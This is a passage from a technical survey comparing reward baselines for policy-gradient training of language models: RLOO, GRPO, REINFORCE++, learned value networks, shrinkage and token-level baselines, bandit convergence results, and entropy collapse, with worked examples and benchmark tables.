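while holding the rewards fixed. A loss of this form is called contrastive: it raises the log-probability of the better response relative to the worse one. The weight is the reward gap, so a pair with scores of 1 and 6 counts fifty times as much as a pair with scores of 3.0 and 3.1.

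The formula closely resembles direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (Cai, 2025) rewrites the DPO gradient as REINFORCE with two responses, a reward of 1 for the preferred one, −1 for the other, and a baseline of 0. The remaining difference is a weight that shrinks as the policy learns to separate the pair. This weight is proportional to $\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w)\big)$, where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the other, and $\hat r(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$.

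RLOO has a similar brake once the KL penalty is included in the reward. Since $R=r-\hat r$, its weight is

$$R_1-R_2=(r_1-r_2)-(\hat r_1-\hat r_2).$$

The weight reaches zero when the gap in $\hat r$ equals the gap in reward-model scores, which is the condition that the optimal policy satisfies. In practice, RLOO compares fresh responses from the current policy and uses the size of the score gap, while DPO normally uses a fixed set of pairs and is trained only on which response people preferred.

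### The group mean and standard deviation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, also samples a group of responses. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_g$:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma_g+\delta},\qquad \sigma_g=\sqrt{\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}(R_j-\mu)^2}.$$

The small constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero when all the rewards are equal. GRPO uses the same amount of compute as RLOO for the same number of responses.

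As Han and Hu showed, subtracting the full group mean only scales down the RLOO update. Let $m_{-i}$ be the mean of the other rewards. The group mean is $\mu=\frac1k R_i+\frac{k-1}{k}m_{-i}$, and therefore

$$R_i-\mu=\frac{k-1}{k}\,(R_i-m_{-i}).$$

In the example, the values on the left side are −2, −1, 0 and 3, each three quarters of the corresponding RLOO advantage. This scaling is the small bias, of order $1/N$ for a group of $N$, that Li and colleagues mention in *The Optimal Token Baseline*. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each step by a running measure of gradient size, so it largely cancels the bias.

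The division matters much more. A second prompt with rewards of 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1 has the same mean as the first, but its responses are nearly tied.

| Method | Rewards 1, 2, 3, 6 | Rewards 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | −2.67, −1.33, 0, 4 | −0.13, 0, 0, 0.13 |
| Group mean only | −2, −1, 0, 3 | −0.10, 0, 0, 0.10 |
| GRPO | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |

GRPO divides every advantage in a group by the same number, so its update for that group points in the same direction as RLOO's. The divisor differs between prompts, so the two methods' updates for the whole batch point in different directions. The first prompt's advantages are about 25 times as far apart as the second's under RLOO, while GRPO puts them slightly further apart for the second prompt, which is the near tie.

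With two responses per prompt, GRPO discards the size of the gap between their scores. The advantages are −1 and 1 whether the scores are 1 and 6 or 3.0 and 3.1.

### When small differences are noise

The best and worst responses to the first prompt differ in score by 5, which corresponds to a 99.3% chance that a person prefers the best. For the second prompt, the gap is 0.2, which corresponds to 55%. Suppose the responses to the second prompt are equally good and the score differences are reward model errors. GRPO still makes a full-sized update, because the squared advantages in a group average 1 (ignoring $\delta$) however close the rewards are. Under RLOO, the average squared advantage is 6.2 for the first prompt and 0.009 for the second.

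A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, and its errors can follow features such as length or tone. The updates these errors cause may therefore not cancel out over many draws, whereas errors that were random each time would only add noise. Suppose the reward model adds 0.1 to slightly longer answers. On the second prompt, this would barely affect RLOO's updates, while GRPO would train on it as strongly as on a real difference of several points. Near ties probably also become more common during training as the responses become more alike.

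The KL penalty also provides less protection when $\sigma_g$ is small. RLOO usually includes the penalty in the reward, but GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term, according to Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer* documentation. GRPO therefore divides the reward by $\sigma_g$ but not the penalty, which is roughly equivalent to multiplying $\beta$ by $\sigma_g$ for each prompt. The effective coefficient is $1.87\beta$ for the first prompt and $0.07\beta$ for the second, so the policy can drift furthest on prompts where the reward model gives the responses similar scores.

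One test supports the idea that methods that use the size of the reward gap cope better with noise. Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the scores, with standard deviations of 1, 3 and 5, and compared RLOO with RAFT, which trains only on the highest-scoring response in each group. RAFT lost far more reward than RLOO at the two higher noise levels. The evidence is indirect because they did not test GRPO, and RAFT and RLOO differ in more than their use of the reward gap.

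### The dispute over dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation keeps GRPO's advantages the same if a developer switches to a reward model whose scores are ten times as large, while RLOO's advantages grow tenfold. It also limits the damage from extreme scores, because no GRPO advantage in a group of $k$ responses can exceed $\sqrt{k-1}$, or 1.73 for four responses. If the reward model wrongly gave the fourth response 60 instead of 6, its RLOO advantage would jump from 4 to 58, but its GRPO advantage would rise only from 1.60 to 1.73.

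However, the spread of the scores is meaningful, even though their zero point is arbitrary. Score differences are log-odds of human preference, and dividing by $\sigma_g$ discards that information, to the extent that the reward model's log-odds are accurate. A single divisor for the whole batch would fix the units without changing the balance between prompts. A larger $\delta$ would also help with near ties. In the example, $\delta=0.1$ cuts the 1.41 to 0.59.

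Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, criticise GRPO's advantage as a biased estimate, and Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, agree. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues cite 2025 work by Liu and colleagues as showing that dividing by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma_g$, biases the objective, and add that it does not improve results. Larger groups do not remove the bias, because GRPO still weights each prompt by $1/\sigma_g$. A defender can reply that weighting prompts equally in the original objective was itself a choice, and that another weighting might train better. With checkable answers and rewards of 1 and 0, a prompt that the model solves half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5 and gets a weight of 2, while one that it solves 99% of the time gets a weight of about 10. The division therefore emphasises prompts that the model almost always or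 almost never solves.

The published comparisons do not settle whether this division helps. Hu and colleagues trained with a reward model and evaluated on Chat-Arena-Hard, where a language model judges responses to difficult user prompts. GRPO scored 46.8 and RLOO 44.6, which favours the division, but a two-point gap on a benchmark of this size could be chance. In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li and colleagues compared the two methods on four benchmarks of mathematics with checkable answers, in each of two settings. GRPO was ahead in five of the eight cases and RLOO in three.

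### Normalising over the whole batch

REINFORCE++ moves both operations from the group to the batch. It can work with a single response per prompt. Each token first gets the reward-model score minus the KL penalties from that token onwards,

$$A_t=r(x,y)-\beta\sum_{i=t}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch. The trainer then subtracts the mean of all these values in the batch and divides by their standard deviation. This costs nothing beyond ordinary REINFORCE. A response does influence the batch mean and standard deviation, so the estimate is slightly biased, but Hu and colleagues answer that both are practically constants when the batch is large. Because the divisor is the same for every prompt, it acts much like a change in the learning rate.

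The batch mean has the same weakness as the moving average, but without the lag. Adding 10 to every score for the second prompt doesn't change which responses people prefer, but if that prompt is in a batch with the first, the batch mean is now 8. After normalisation, the first prompt's advantages are −1.35, −1.16, −0.97 and −0.39, and the second prompt's are 0.95, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.99. The best response to the first prompt gets a negative advantage and the worst response to the second gets a positive one. These errors cancel on average, but they outweigh the differences between responses in any one batch.

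Hu and colleagues knowingly accept a less accurate baseline for each prompt. They argue that RLHF trains a policy on one set of prompts and evaluates it on others, and that the reward is only a proxy. They think that combining a precise baseline for each prompt with several responses per prompt helps the policy overfit easy prompts and exploit the reward model. They tested this with 20,000 training prompts and a reward model trained on about 700,000 human comparisons.

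| Method | Chat-Arena-Hard score | Mean length in tokens | Average on mathematics and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 46.7 | 832 | 85.5 |
| REINFORCE++ with group mean | 44.2 | 834 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 46.8 | 860 | 83.5 |
| RLOO | 44.6 | 866 | 82.7 |
| ReMax | 45.1 | 805 | 83.3 |

The last column averages four tests outside the RLHF task, on which the model averaged 82.4 before training. For ReMax, it shows the average of the four scores in the paper, although the paper prints 84.05. REINFORCE++ leads mostly because of HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, where it solved 141 and GRPO solved 132. On the other three tests, REINFORCE++ beats ReMax by an average of less than half a point.

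GRPO's training reward and KL divergence both rose faster than REINFORCE++'s. Hu and colleagues interpret this as exploitation of the reward model, because GRPO did no better on the benchmark. They may be right, but GRPO may just have taken larger steps. Comparing the two methods at the same KL divergence would help tell these explanations apart.

In their most striking experiment, which used problems with checkable answers, they trained a 7-billion-weight mathematics model on only the 30 problems of a 2024 competition and tested it on the 2025 problems. GRPO reached 95% on the training problems but solved only 0.4% of the new ones with sixteen attempts per problem. REINFORCE++ reached 71% on the training problems and 40% on the new ones with the same number of attempts. GRPO's answers had shrunk to about 30 tokens, against 425 for REINFORCE++, which suggests that the model had memorised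 results. The test shows that GRPO can overfit badly, though thirty problems is far fewer than anyone would normally use. The methods differ in the divisor and the KL estimate as well as in the baseline, so the test does not show that the per-prompt mean caused the overfitting.

Hu and colleagues also offer a version, introduced for reasoning tasks, that restores the per-prompt mean. It subtracts the group mean first and then normalises over the batch. With the two example prompts, the advantages are −1.51, −0.76, 0 and 2.27 for the first and −0.08, 0, 0 and 0.08 for the second, with or without the added 10. This removes the arbitrary offsets and keeps advantages small when rewards are nearly tied. In their RLHF test, however, this version scored lowest.

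### A learned value network

PPO's value network can also serve purely as a baseline. The trainer fits it by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and the reward that actually followed, and the advantage of token $t$ is

$$A_t=\sum_{i=t}^{T}R_i-V(x,y_{<t}).$$

This is unbiased even if the network's predictions are poor, since $V$ does not depend on token $t$ or anything after it. The formula is PPO's advantage at $\lambda=1$, and a lower $\lambda$ introduces bias. Ahmadian and colleagues tested four values of $\lambda$ with Llama 7B on assistant dialogues. The reward was highest at $\lambda=1$ and fell with each step down to 0, evidently because the added bias outweighed the reduction in noise.

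A value network needs only one response per prompt, and it can adjust the baseline partway through a response, for example after an obvious mistake. It can also learn from similar prompts, which Hu and colleagues suggest makes PPO less prone to overfitting single prompts.

A learned baseline needs a value network, which takes a lot of memory. In the ReMax team's measurements with a model of 7 billion weights, the value network and its training took up 46% of GPU memory, compared with 4% for the reward model. The network also has its own learning rate to tune, and it has to keep up with a changing policy. In the experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues, REINFORCE with a learned baseline at $\lambda=1$ won 70.4% of comparisons on summaries and 36.4% and 52.3% on dialogues. The moving average, which needs no value network, did slightly better on all three, with 70.7%, 37.9% and 55.3%. The difference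 between the two methods also involves the per-token view of rewards, but the experiments give no evidence that the learned baseline was worth the extra memory and tuning.

### Shrinkage baselines

The group mean follows each prompt but is noisy in small groups. The batch mean is stable but ignores the prompt. Zeng and colleagues combine the two. They draw on a result in statistics from the 1950s and 1960s, due to Stein and James: when estimating three or more averages at once, pulling each estimate towards a common value reduces the total error. For response $j$ to prompt $i$, their baseline is

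$$b_{ij}=(1-\lambda)\,m_{i,-j}+\lambda\,\bar m_{-i},$$

where $m_{i,-j}$ is the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt and $\bar m_{-i}$ is the mean over all other prompts in the batch. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the one in PPO.) With $n$ prompts and $k$ responses to each, the best weight is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{v}{s+v}.$$

Here $v$ is the average variance of rewards within a prompt divided by $k-1$, and $s$ is the variance of the expected reward between prompts. The baseline gives more weight to the batch when groups are small and noisy, and more to the group when expected rewards differ a lot between prompts.

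For instance, if a batch has 64 prompts with four responses each, an average variance within prompts of 3, and a variance between prompts of 4, then $v=1$ and $\lambda^*=0.197$. If the other prompts average 5, the baseline for the response with reward 6 rises from 2 to 2.59, and its advantage falls from 4 to 3.41. The trainer estimates $v$ and $s$ from the other prompts in the batch, so the calculation needs no extra responses or new settings. The baseline is a biased estimate of the expected reward because it uses rewards from other prompts, but the gradient remains unbiased because no part of the baseline depends on the response whose reward it is subtracted from.

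Zeng and colleagues measured gradient variance from the spread between gradients of small sub-batches. The shrinkage baseline lowered it by 11.2%, 17.4%, 31.6% and 67.1% relative to RLOO in four experiments with different models. Most of their training used checkable answers, but in one RLHF experiment they trained Llama 3.2 3B on 179,000 prompts with a reward model of 8 billion weights. There, the shrinkage baseline raised the win rate from RLOO's 55.3% to 56.7% on Arena-Hard, from 5.6% to 7.4% on a newer version of the benchmark, and from 20.2% to 23.4% on creative writing. Each gain is only about the size of the sampling error expected from a few hundred prompts.

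They also compared six baselines on school mathematics problems with checkable answers, using a model with half a billion parameters and five random seeds per setting. The shrinkage baseline had the highest accuracy with two, four and eight responses per prompt, at 55.2%, 57.3% and 58.9% respectively. The other five, which included GRPO, RLOO, ReMax and REINFORCE++, were within 1.2 percentage points of one another at each group size. Batch-wide averages did relatively well with two responses and group means with eight, as the theory predicts. Increasing the number of responses from two to eight improved accuracy more than any change of baseline did.

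### Token-level baselines

The other recent line of work goes back to the optimal baseline, which gives more weight to the rewards of responses with large gradients. *The Optimal Token Baseline* applies this weighting separately at each token position $t$:

$$b_t=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}G_t^{(i)}\,W_t^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}W_t^{(i)}}.$$

$G_t^{(i)}$ is the reward of response $i$ from token $t$ onwards, and $W_t^{(i)}$ is the sum of the estimated squared gradient norms of its tokens up to $t$. Suppose the four example responses have equal weights early on, which gives a baseline of 3. If the best response then reaches a passage where the policy spreads its probability over many possible tokens, and its weight grows to three times that of the others, the baseline rises to $(1+2+3+3\times6)/6=4$. The advantage of the best response falls from 3 to 2. The method needs no value network.

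Hao and colleagues proposed a simpler version in 2025 that uses the length of a response in place of its gradient norm. Li and colleagues object that length is a poor substitute. In their mathematics runs, responses of equal length had very different estimated norms, and within a group the longer responses tended to have smaller ones. These results also count against the expectation that the optimal baseline lies above the mean because longer responses have larger gradients.

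Their results all come from tasks with checkable answers. They report that Qwen3-8B-Base scored 29.0% with RLOO, 31.4% with GRPO, 33.1% with gradient weighting of whole responses, and 37.3% with the token-level version on competition problems from 2024. The corresponding scores on the 2025 problems were 24.4%, 25.3%, 30.1% and 30.3%. Weighting whole responses beat both RLOO and GRPO on both tests, and varying the weight by token added 4.2 points on the 2024 problems but only 0.2 on the 2025 problems. Each figure is the highest score during the run, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate more.

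The practical formula includes each response in its own baseline, which biases the gradient. Because the weights are unequal, this bias can be larger than that of the group mean, although Li and colleagues compare the two and call the formula's bias negligible. If response $i$ has a share $w_i$ of the total weight, its advantage is multiplied by $1-w_i$, so advantages shrink the most for the responses with the largest gradients. In the earlier two-response example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the true gradient is 0.09. With a group of four, the practical formula gives an average of 0.026 and the plain group mean gives 0.0675. That example is extreme, since one squared norm is 81 times the other, and the bias fades in large groups. Leaving each response out of its own weighted average would remove the bias.

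It is unclear how much this method would help with reward models. The mathematics runs allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens, and gradient noise builds up with length. RLHF responses are often a few hundred tokens or fewer, so there may be less noise to remove.

### What libraries and recent recipes use

The RLOO trainer in TRL, Hugging Face's training library, has defaults close to the plain method: two responses per prompt, $\beta=0.05$, one gradient step per batch and no normalisation of the advantages. With these settings, it minimises the contrastive loss above. Hu and colleagues distribute REINFORCE++ through OpenRLHF, another open-source library. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses REINFORCE and recommends the leave-one-out baseline when several responses per prompt are available.

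Group baselines have become standard for tasks with checkable answers. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made GRPO widely known in early 2025, was trained with rewards normalized by the group mean and standard deviation. Some developers have since stopped dividing by the standard deviation. Zeng and colleagues also omit this step, citing a later DeepSeek report and a large empirical study by Khatri and colleagues, both from 2025. Subtracting only the group mean is equivalent to RLOO up to a constant factor. Zeng and colleagues' survey of published recipes found that groups of 2, 4 or 8 responses are typical, and that even large industrial runs rarely use more than 32.

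## Can the choice of baseline change where training ends up?

A valid baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, but it can still affect where training ends up. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that, at least in small problems, two baselines with exactly the same gradient variance can lead to different final policies. This happens because the policy generates its own training data, so an unlucky update changes what the policy samples next, and those samples determine the next update.

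### Equal variance, different updates

In the earlier example, response A has a reward of 10, response B has a reward of 9, and the policy gives A a probability of 0.9. The minimum-variance baseline is 9.1. The variance depends only on the baseline's distance from that value, so baselines of 8.6 and 9.6 give equally noisy gradient estimates.

| Baseline | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Estimate if A | Estimate if B | Average | Variance |
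|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.14 | −0.36 | 0.09 | 0.0225 |
| 9.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.0225 |

With the lower baseline, both advantages are positive, so every draw makes the sampled response more likely. A draw of B moves the policy in the wrong direction by four times the true gradient. With the higher baseline, drawing either response makes A more likely. The two sets of estimates are mirror images around 0.09, so they have the same average and variance.

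Chung and colleagues use the term "committal behaviour" for the effect of a low baseline. Most sampled actions get positive advantages, so the policy repeats whatever it sampled, good or bad, and soon becomes nearly deterministic. A high baseline gives most sampled actions negative advantages, so each draw shifts probability towards other actions. The policy then explores for longer, though it may learn more slowly.

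### Three arms

Most of their experiments use bandits with two or three actions, traditionally called arms, and the natural policy gradient. This variant of REINFORCE measures a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, not by how far it moves the weights. For a policy with one logit per arm, it adds

$$\alpha\,\frac{r(a)-b}{\pi(a)}$$

to the logit of the sampled arm $a$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. Because of the division by $\pi(a)$, a draw of a rare arm causes a very large update.

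In the main experiment, the three arms gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy initially chose them with probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%, so it usually picked the worst arm. Chung and colleagues ran the experiment 15 times with each baseline. With the minimum-variance baseline lowered by one half, the policy quickly settled on a single arm, which in some runs was the 0.7 arm. With the same baseline raised by one half, all 15 runs reached the best arm. Some runs also failed with the unshifted minimum-variance baseline. With the expected reward as the baseline, no run failed, but learning was slow.

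The bad starting point made these differences larger. When all three arms started with equal probability, the minimum-variance baseline and the expected reward both did very well, and only the low baseline still had runs that missed the best arm. Smaller step sizes also reduced the differences.

The minimum-variance baseline can fail because it sometimes falls below 0.7, and each draw of the second-best arm then makes that arm more likely. Chung and colleagues proved that a run can settle on that arm permanently. They also proved that any baseline between 0.7 and 1 leads to the best arm with probability 1, even though its variance is higher. Only the best arm then has a positive advantage, so every draw of any arm makes the best one more likely. Such a baseline has little practical use for language models because the trainer would need to know the highest and second-highest rewards among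 a vast number of possible responses.

The result is another argument for using the expected reward, the usual choice of baseline. Once a policy prefers good actions, the expected reward is usually higher than the minimum-variance baseline (9.9 versus 9.1 in the example with A and B). It then gives slightly noisier gradient estimates but is less committal.

### How a run can stay on the wrong arm forever

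The simplest example of failure has two arms, with rewards of 1 and 0, and a baseline of −1. Chung and colleagues ran 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. At the smallest step size, 5% of runs got stuck on the worse arm, compared with 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

Let $p$ be the probability of the better arm and $\theta$ its logit. Drawing the better arm raises $\theta$ by $2\alpha/p$, and drawing the worse arm lowers it by $\alpha/(1-p)$. The average change is therefore $2\alpha-\alpha=\alpha$, which is always toward the better arm. The average of $\theta$ over many runs rises without limit, but some individual runs go to minus infinity.

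Suppose a run starts at $\theta=0$ and draws the worse arm every time. Each draw lowers $\theta$ by at least $\alpha$, so after $t$ draws the probability of the better arm is at most $e^{-\alpha t}$. The probability of never drawing the better arm is the infinite product

$$(1-p_0)(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots$$

The terms of $p_0+p_1+p_2+\dots$ shrink exponentially, so the sum is finite, which keeps the infinite product above zero. With a step size of 1, the better arm's chances on successive draws are at most 50%, 27%, 12%, 5%, 2% and so on. Multiplying the chances of missing it each time gives about 0.30, so at least 30% of such runs would never try the better arm.

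The outcome depends on how fast the chance of trying the better arm shrinks. If that chance were $1/(t+1)$ on draw $t$, the probability of seeing only the worse arm in the first $T$ draws would be $\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdots\frac{T}{T+1}=\frac{1}{T+1}$, which goes to zero, so the policy would be certain to try the better arm eventually. If the chance were $1/(t+1)^2$, this probability would converge to one half, and half of all runs would never try the better arm.

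In this two-armed problem the minimum-variance baseline is $1-p$, and Chung and colleagues analysed the effect of adding a constant $\epsilon$ to it. If $\epsilon$ is below −1, a run can get stuck on the worse arm forever. If it is between −1 and 1, the policy converges to the better arm. If it is 1 or more, $\theta$ eventually exceeds any given level but may not stay above it. Shifts of −1.5 and 1.5 therefore give the same variance but provably different long-run behaviour.

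### Why the expected reward prevents permanent failure

Mei, Chung and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* that natural policy gradient training can fail permanently without a baseline, but reaches the best action with probability 1 when the baseline $b$ is the expected reward. Variance cannot explain the difference, because it is unbounded in both cases. The mean squared update contains a term $(r(a)-b)^2/\pi(a)$ for every action, which grows without limit as the action's probability approaches zero, whether $b$ is zero or the expected reward.

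Mei and colleagues found that the baseline works by making updates less aggressive when the policy is close to deterministic. Suppose the policy in the three-armed bandit has probabilities of 0.1%, 98% and 1.9% for the arms that pay 1, 0.7 and 0. Without a baseline, drawing the second arm raises its logit by $0.7/0.98=0.714$ times the step size. The expected reward is 0.687, and using it as the baseline reduces the increase to $0.013/0.98=0.013$ times the step size, about 54 times less. As the probability of the second arm approaches 1, the expected reward approaches 0.7 and the increase approaches zero.

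The committal rate measures aggressiveness by how fast $1-\pi(a)$ shrinks if the policy samples the same action $a$ forever. If it shrinks like $1/t^\kappa$, the committal rate is $\kappa$. Without a baseline it shrinks exponentially, so the rate is infinite. With the expected reward as the baseline, the rate is 1, which is just slow enough that the policy is certain to sample every other action again. When it samples the best arm, that arm gains probability, the expected reward rises above 0.7, and draws of the second arm start to lower that arm's probability.

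With this baseline, the gap between the policy's expected reward and the best possible reward shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. But the proof uses the true expected reward, and Mei and colleagues left open what happens when the trainer has to estimate it. The bound also grows with the inverse square of the best action's lowest probability during the run, so a bad start can make it enormous. In one simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the best action had a mean reward of 0.97, and the policy started with 88% of its probability on an action with a mean reward of 0.95. The policy took about 8 million updates to move away from that action. A language model run of a few hundred steps would end long before that, so a guarantee of eventual success is of little use for predicting where such a run stops.

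### Plain policy gradients are safer

Language models are usually trained with the plain gradient, which, unlike the natural gradient, does not divide by the probability of the sampled action. In the two-armed problem with a baseline of −1, each draw of the worse arm lowers $\theta$ by $\alpha p$, so the steps shrink as the better arm becomes less likely. With a step size of 0.1, the better arm still has a probability of about 1% after a thousand consecutive draws of the worse arm, compared with less than $10^{-43}$ under the natural gradient.

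Chung and colleagues proved that plain policy gradient converges to the better of two arms with any bounded baseline. In their experiments, training could still spend a long time near a bad policy when the baseline was negative. With three arms and equal starting probabilities, all runs found the best arm in the time allowed except some with the low baseline.

Chung and colleagues got less consistent results on a task with several steps. An agent had to cross a grid of four rooms to reach a goal worth 1, passing nearer goals worth 0.6 and 0.3. With the natural gradient, lower baselines made the policy deterministic sooner, and the lowest one left it unable to reach any goal. With the plain gradient, shifting the baseline up or down by the same amount made little difference. When they scaled the shift to the size of the advantages, the policy with the higher baseline stayed more random but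 earned less reward.

### What carries over to language models

Batches weaken the effect in language models. In the first example, baselines of 8.6 and 9.6 give estimates with the same average and variance but different asymmetry (skewness). Averaging independent draws reduces this asymmetry, by a factor of about 23 for 512 draws. Small learning rates weaken the effect in the same way, because many updates add up before the policy changes much.

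Group baselines also limit how strongly a policy commits to one response. If the policy gives the same response four times, a group baseline assigns all four an advantage of zero, whereas a low constant baseline would reinforce them all. The KL penalty also discourages a fully deterministic policy, but only weakly at the usual small coefficients.

Reward model scores have an arbitrary zero point, which creates a risk that bandits with known rewards do not have. REINFORCE without a baseline is committal (it makes whatever it samples more likely) if the scores happen to be mostly positive, and noncommittal if they are mostly negative. A moving average is committal while rewards are rising, and a batch-wide mean is committal on prompts whose scores have a high offset. The leave-one-out mean avoids these problems, apart from sampling error.

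Adam's effect is less clear. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let Gains FADE* that reinforcing one token lowers the logits of all the others in proportion to their probabilities. The logit of a token the policy never samples therefore gets a push proportional to the token's probability times the negative sum of the advantages. This push is negligible under the plain gradient, but Adam rescales it, so all unsampled tokens' logits move by roughly the same amount. If the baseline is too low and the advantages have a positive sum, these logits all fall together. In this respect, Adam may restore some of the natural gradient's aggressiveness.

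By contrast, *Zero Collapse* (2026) reports that a baseline helped REINFORCE stay in the high-reward region in environments where the reward drops abruptly to zero. The benefit was much smaller with adaptive step sizes. The comparison is confounded because the learned baseline also affected how the optimiser scaled its updates.

### Entropy collapse

In language models, researchers usually look for early commitment by measuring the policy's entropy, the average of $-\log\pi$ over possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when the policy is certain of the next token. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a rapid fall in entropy, or entropy collapse, as a common problem with methods like GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains how the collapse perpetuates itself. As the policy concentrates on its most likely phrases and initial guesses, the responses in a group become alike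 and get similar rewards. The advantages then shrink towards zero, and learning stops. A group baseline therefore stops reinforcing a policy that repeats itself, but it doesn't push the policy back towards more varied responses.

The baseline is not an obvious cause of this collapse, because for a small step the expected change in entropy depends on the expected update, which a valid baseline does not affect. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, tested this by training a 2-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers. When the responses came from exactly the policy being trained, adding a constant to the advantages had no measurable effect on entropy.

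The result changed when the generating software sampled only from the more likely tokens, a common setting called truncated sampling. Adding 0.1 to every advantage then lowered entropy by about 0.011 nats per step, from a starting value of about 0.30, and subtracting 0.1 raised it by the same amount. The direction matches committal behaviour, but the mechanism is different because the baseline now changes the average update, as in the earlier example of mismatched generation and training software. With a low baseline, training reinforces the likely tokens that the generator samples, at the expense of tokens it never samples. The effects on entropy reversed when the generator instead sampled at a higher temperature, which flattens the distribution.

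A group mean does not fully prevent this. It makes the advantages add up to zero over responses, but many trainers weight each response by its number of tokens. Failed responses were longer in these runs, so negative advantages counted for more, as if the baseline were too high. With a 9-billion-parameter model and truncated sampling, this imbalance raised entropy by 0.215 nats in ten steps, and accuracy fell from 78.7% to 75.3%. Adjusting the baseline so that the token-weighted advantages added up to zero raised accuracy to 83.5%. With exact sampling, both baselines reached about 84%.

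The opposite error occurred in some runs with the smaller model, where the trainer counted responses that hit the length limit as failures when computing the mean but left them out of the update. The remaining advantages were positive on balance, and entropy fell to 0.07 nats within 100 steps. In the long runs with truncated sampling, adjusting the baseline so that the token-weighted advantages added up to zero delayed the entropy explosion by only 17 or 18 steps. Making the training software use the same truncated distribution as the generator prevented the explosion.

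A low baseline can be useful when the responses come from an older policy. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that a baseline $c$ then adds $-c\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$ to the loss, where $\mu$ is the policy that generated the responses and $\pi$ is the policy being trained. A negative $c$ pulls $\pi$ towards $\mu$, and a positive $c$ pushes it away. The AsymRE method lowers the baseline on purpose, which *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) interprets as imitation of the older policy. The pull towards the older policy can keep training stable, but it also slows movement away from the old responses.

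Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) attribute both the collapse and the explosion of entropy to the mean baseline in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*. They argue that a higher baseline always raises entropy, even when the responses come from the current policy. But their formula for the change in entropy holds only if the advantages average to zero. With any baseline other than the mean, the update to the logits has an extra term that exactly cancels the baseline's effect. This result agrees with the measurements by Wang and colleagues.

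The method stabilised entropy and improved accuracy on competition mathematics, but it does more than shift the baseline. For answers scored 1 or 0, it reinforces only correct answers on hard prompts and penalises only wrong answers on easy ones. About 80% of responses get an advantage of zero.

Decugis and colleagues changed the relative weight of successes and failures directly, by dividing all negative advantages by a constant. In training on programming problems, giving successes more weight made entropy collapse, and giving failures more weight made it rise. They recommend starting with equal weight and giving failures more only if entropy collapses. Their smaller models needed more weight on failures than their larger ones. This intervention also changes the average gradient, so it does not isolate the effect Chung and colleagues found. Higher entropy did not come with more varied answers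 in these runs, so entropy is an imperfect measure of useful exploration.

### CoRPO and baselines with a floor

*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument about aggressive updates to GRPO. The mean of a small group falls below the true expected reward about half the time, which inflates the advantage of every response in the group. The mean also falls above the true value about half the time, and for an independent baseline these errors cancel in the average gradient. The argument therefore requires inflated advantages to do more harm than deflated ones, by causing early commitment. The bandit results make this plausible, but Garg and colleagues do not test it separately.

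Their second objection is that using a group mean as the baseline can reinforce wrong answers. If most responses in a group fail badly, one that fails less badly gets a positive advantage. In one of their examples, a failed response had a reward of −1 and the group mean was −1.125, so its advantage was 0.125. In a batch from early in a GRPO run, 18% of responses were failures with positive advantages. Reinforcing the less bad failure is correct if its higher reward reflects real progress, but harmful if the difference between failing grades is meaningless.

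CoRPO uses the group mean as the baseline but does not let it fall below the lowest reward that counts as correct:

$$b=\max(R_{\text{min}},\,\mu).$$

With a floor of 0, the failed response in the example has an advantage of −1. The floor applied to about 70% of responses early in training and about 20% by the end, when the method had become mostly ordinary group-mean training.

Garg and colleagues tested CoRPO by training Qwen3-8B to judge which of two solutions to a coding or mathematics problem was correct, a task with checkable answers. The table shows average accuracy over 16 attempts per problem.

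| Training task | Test task | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

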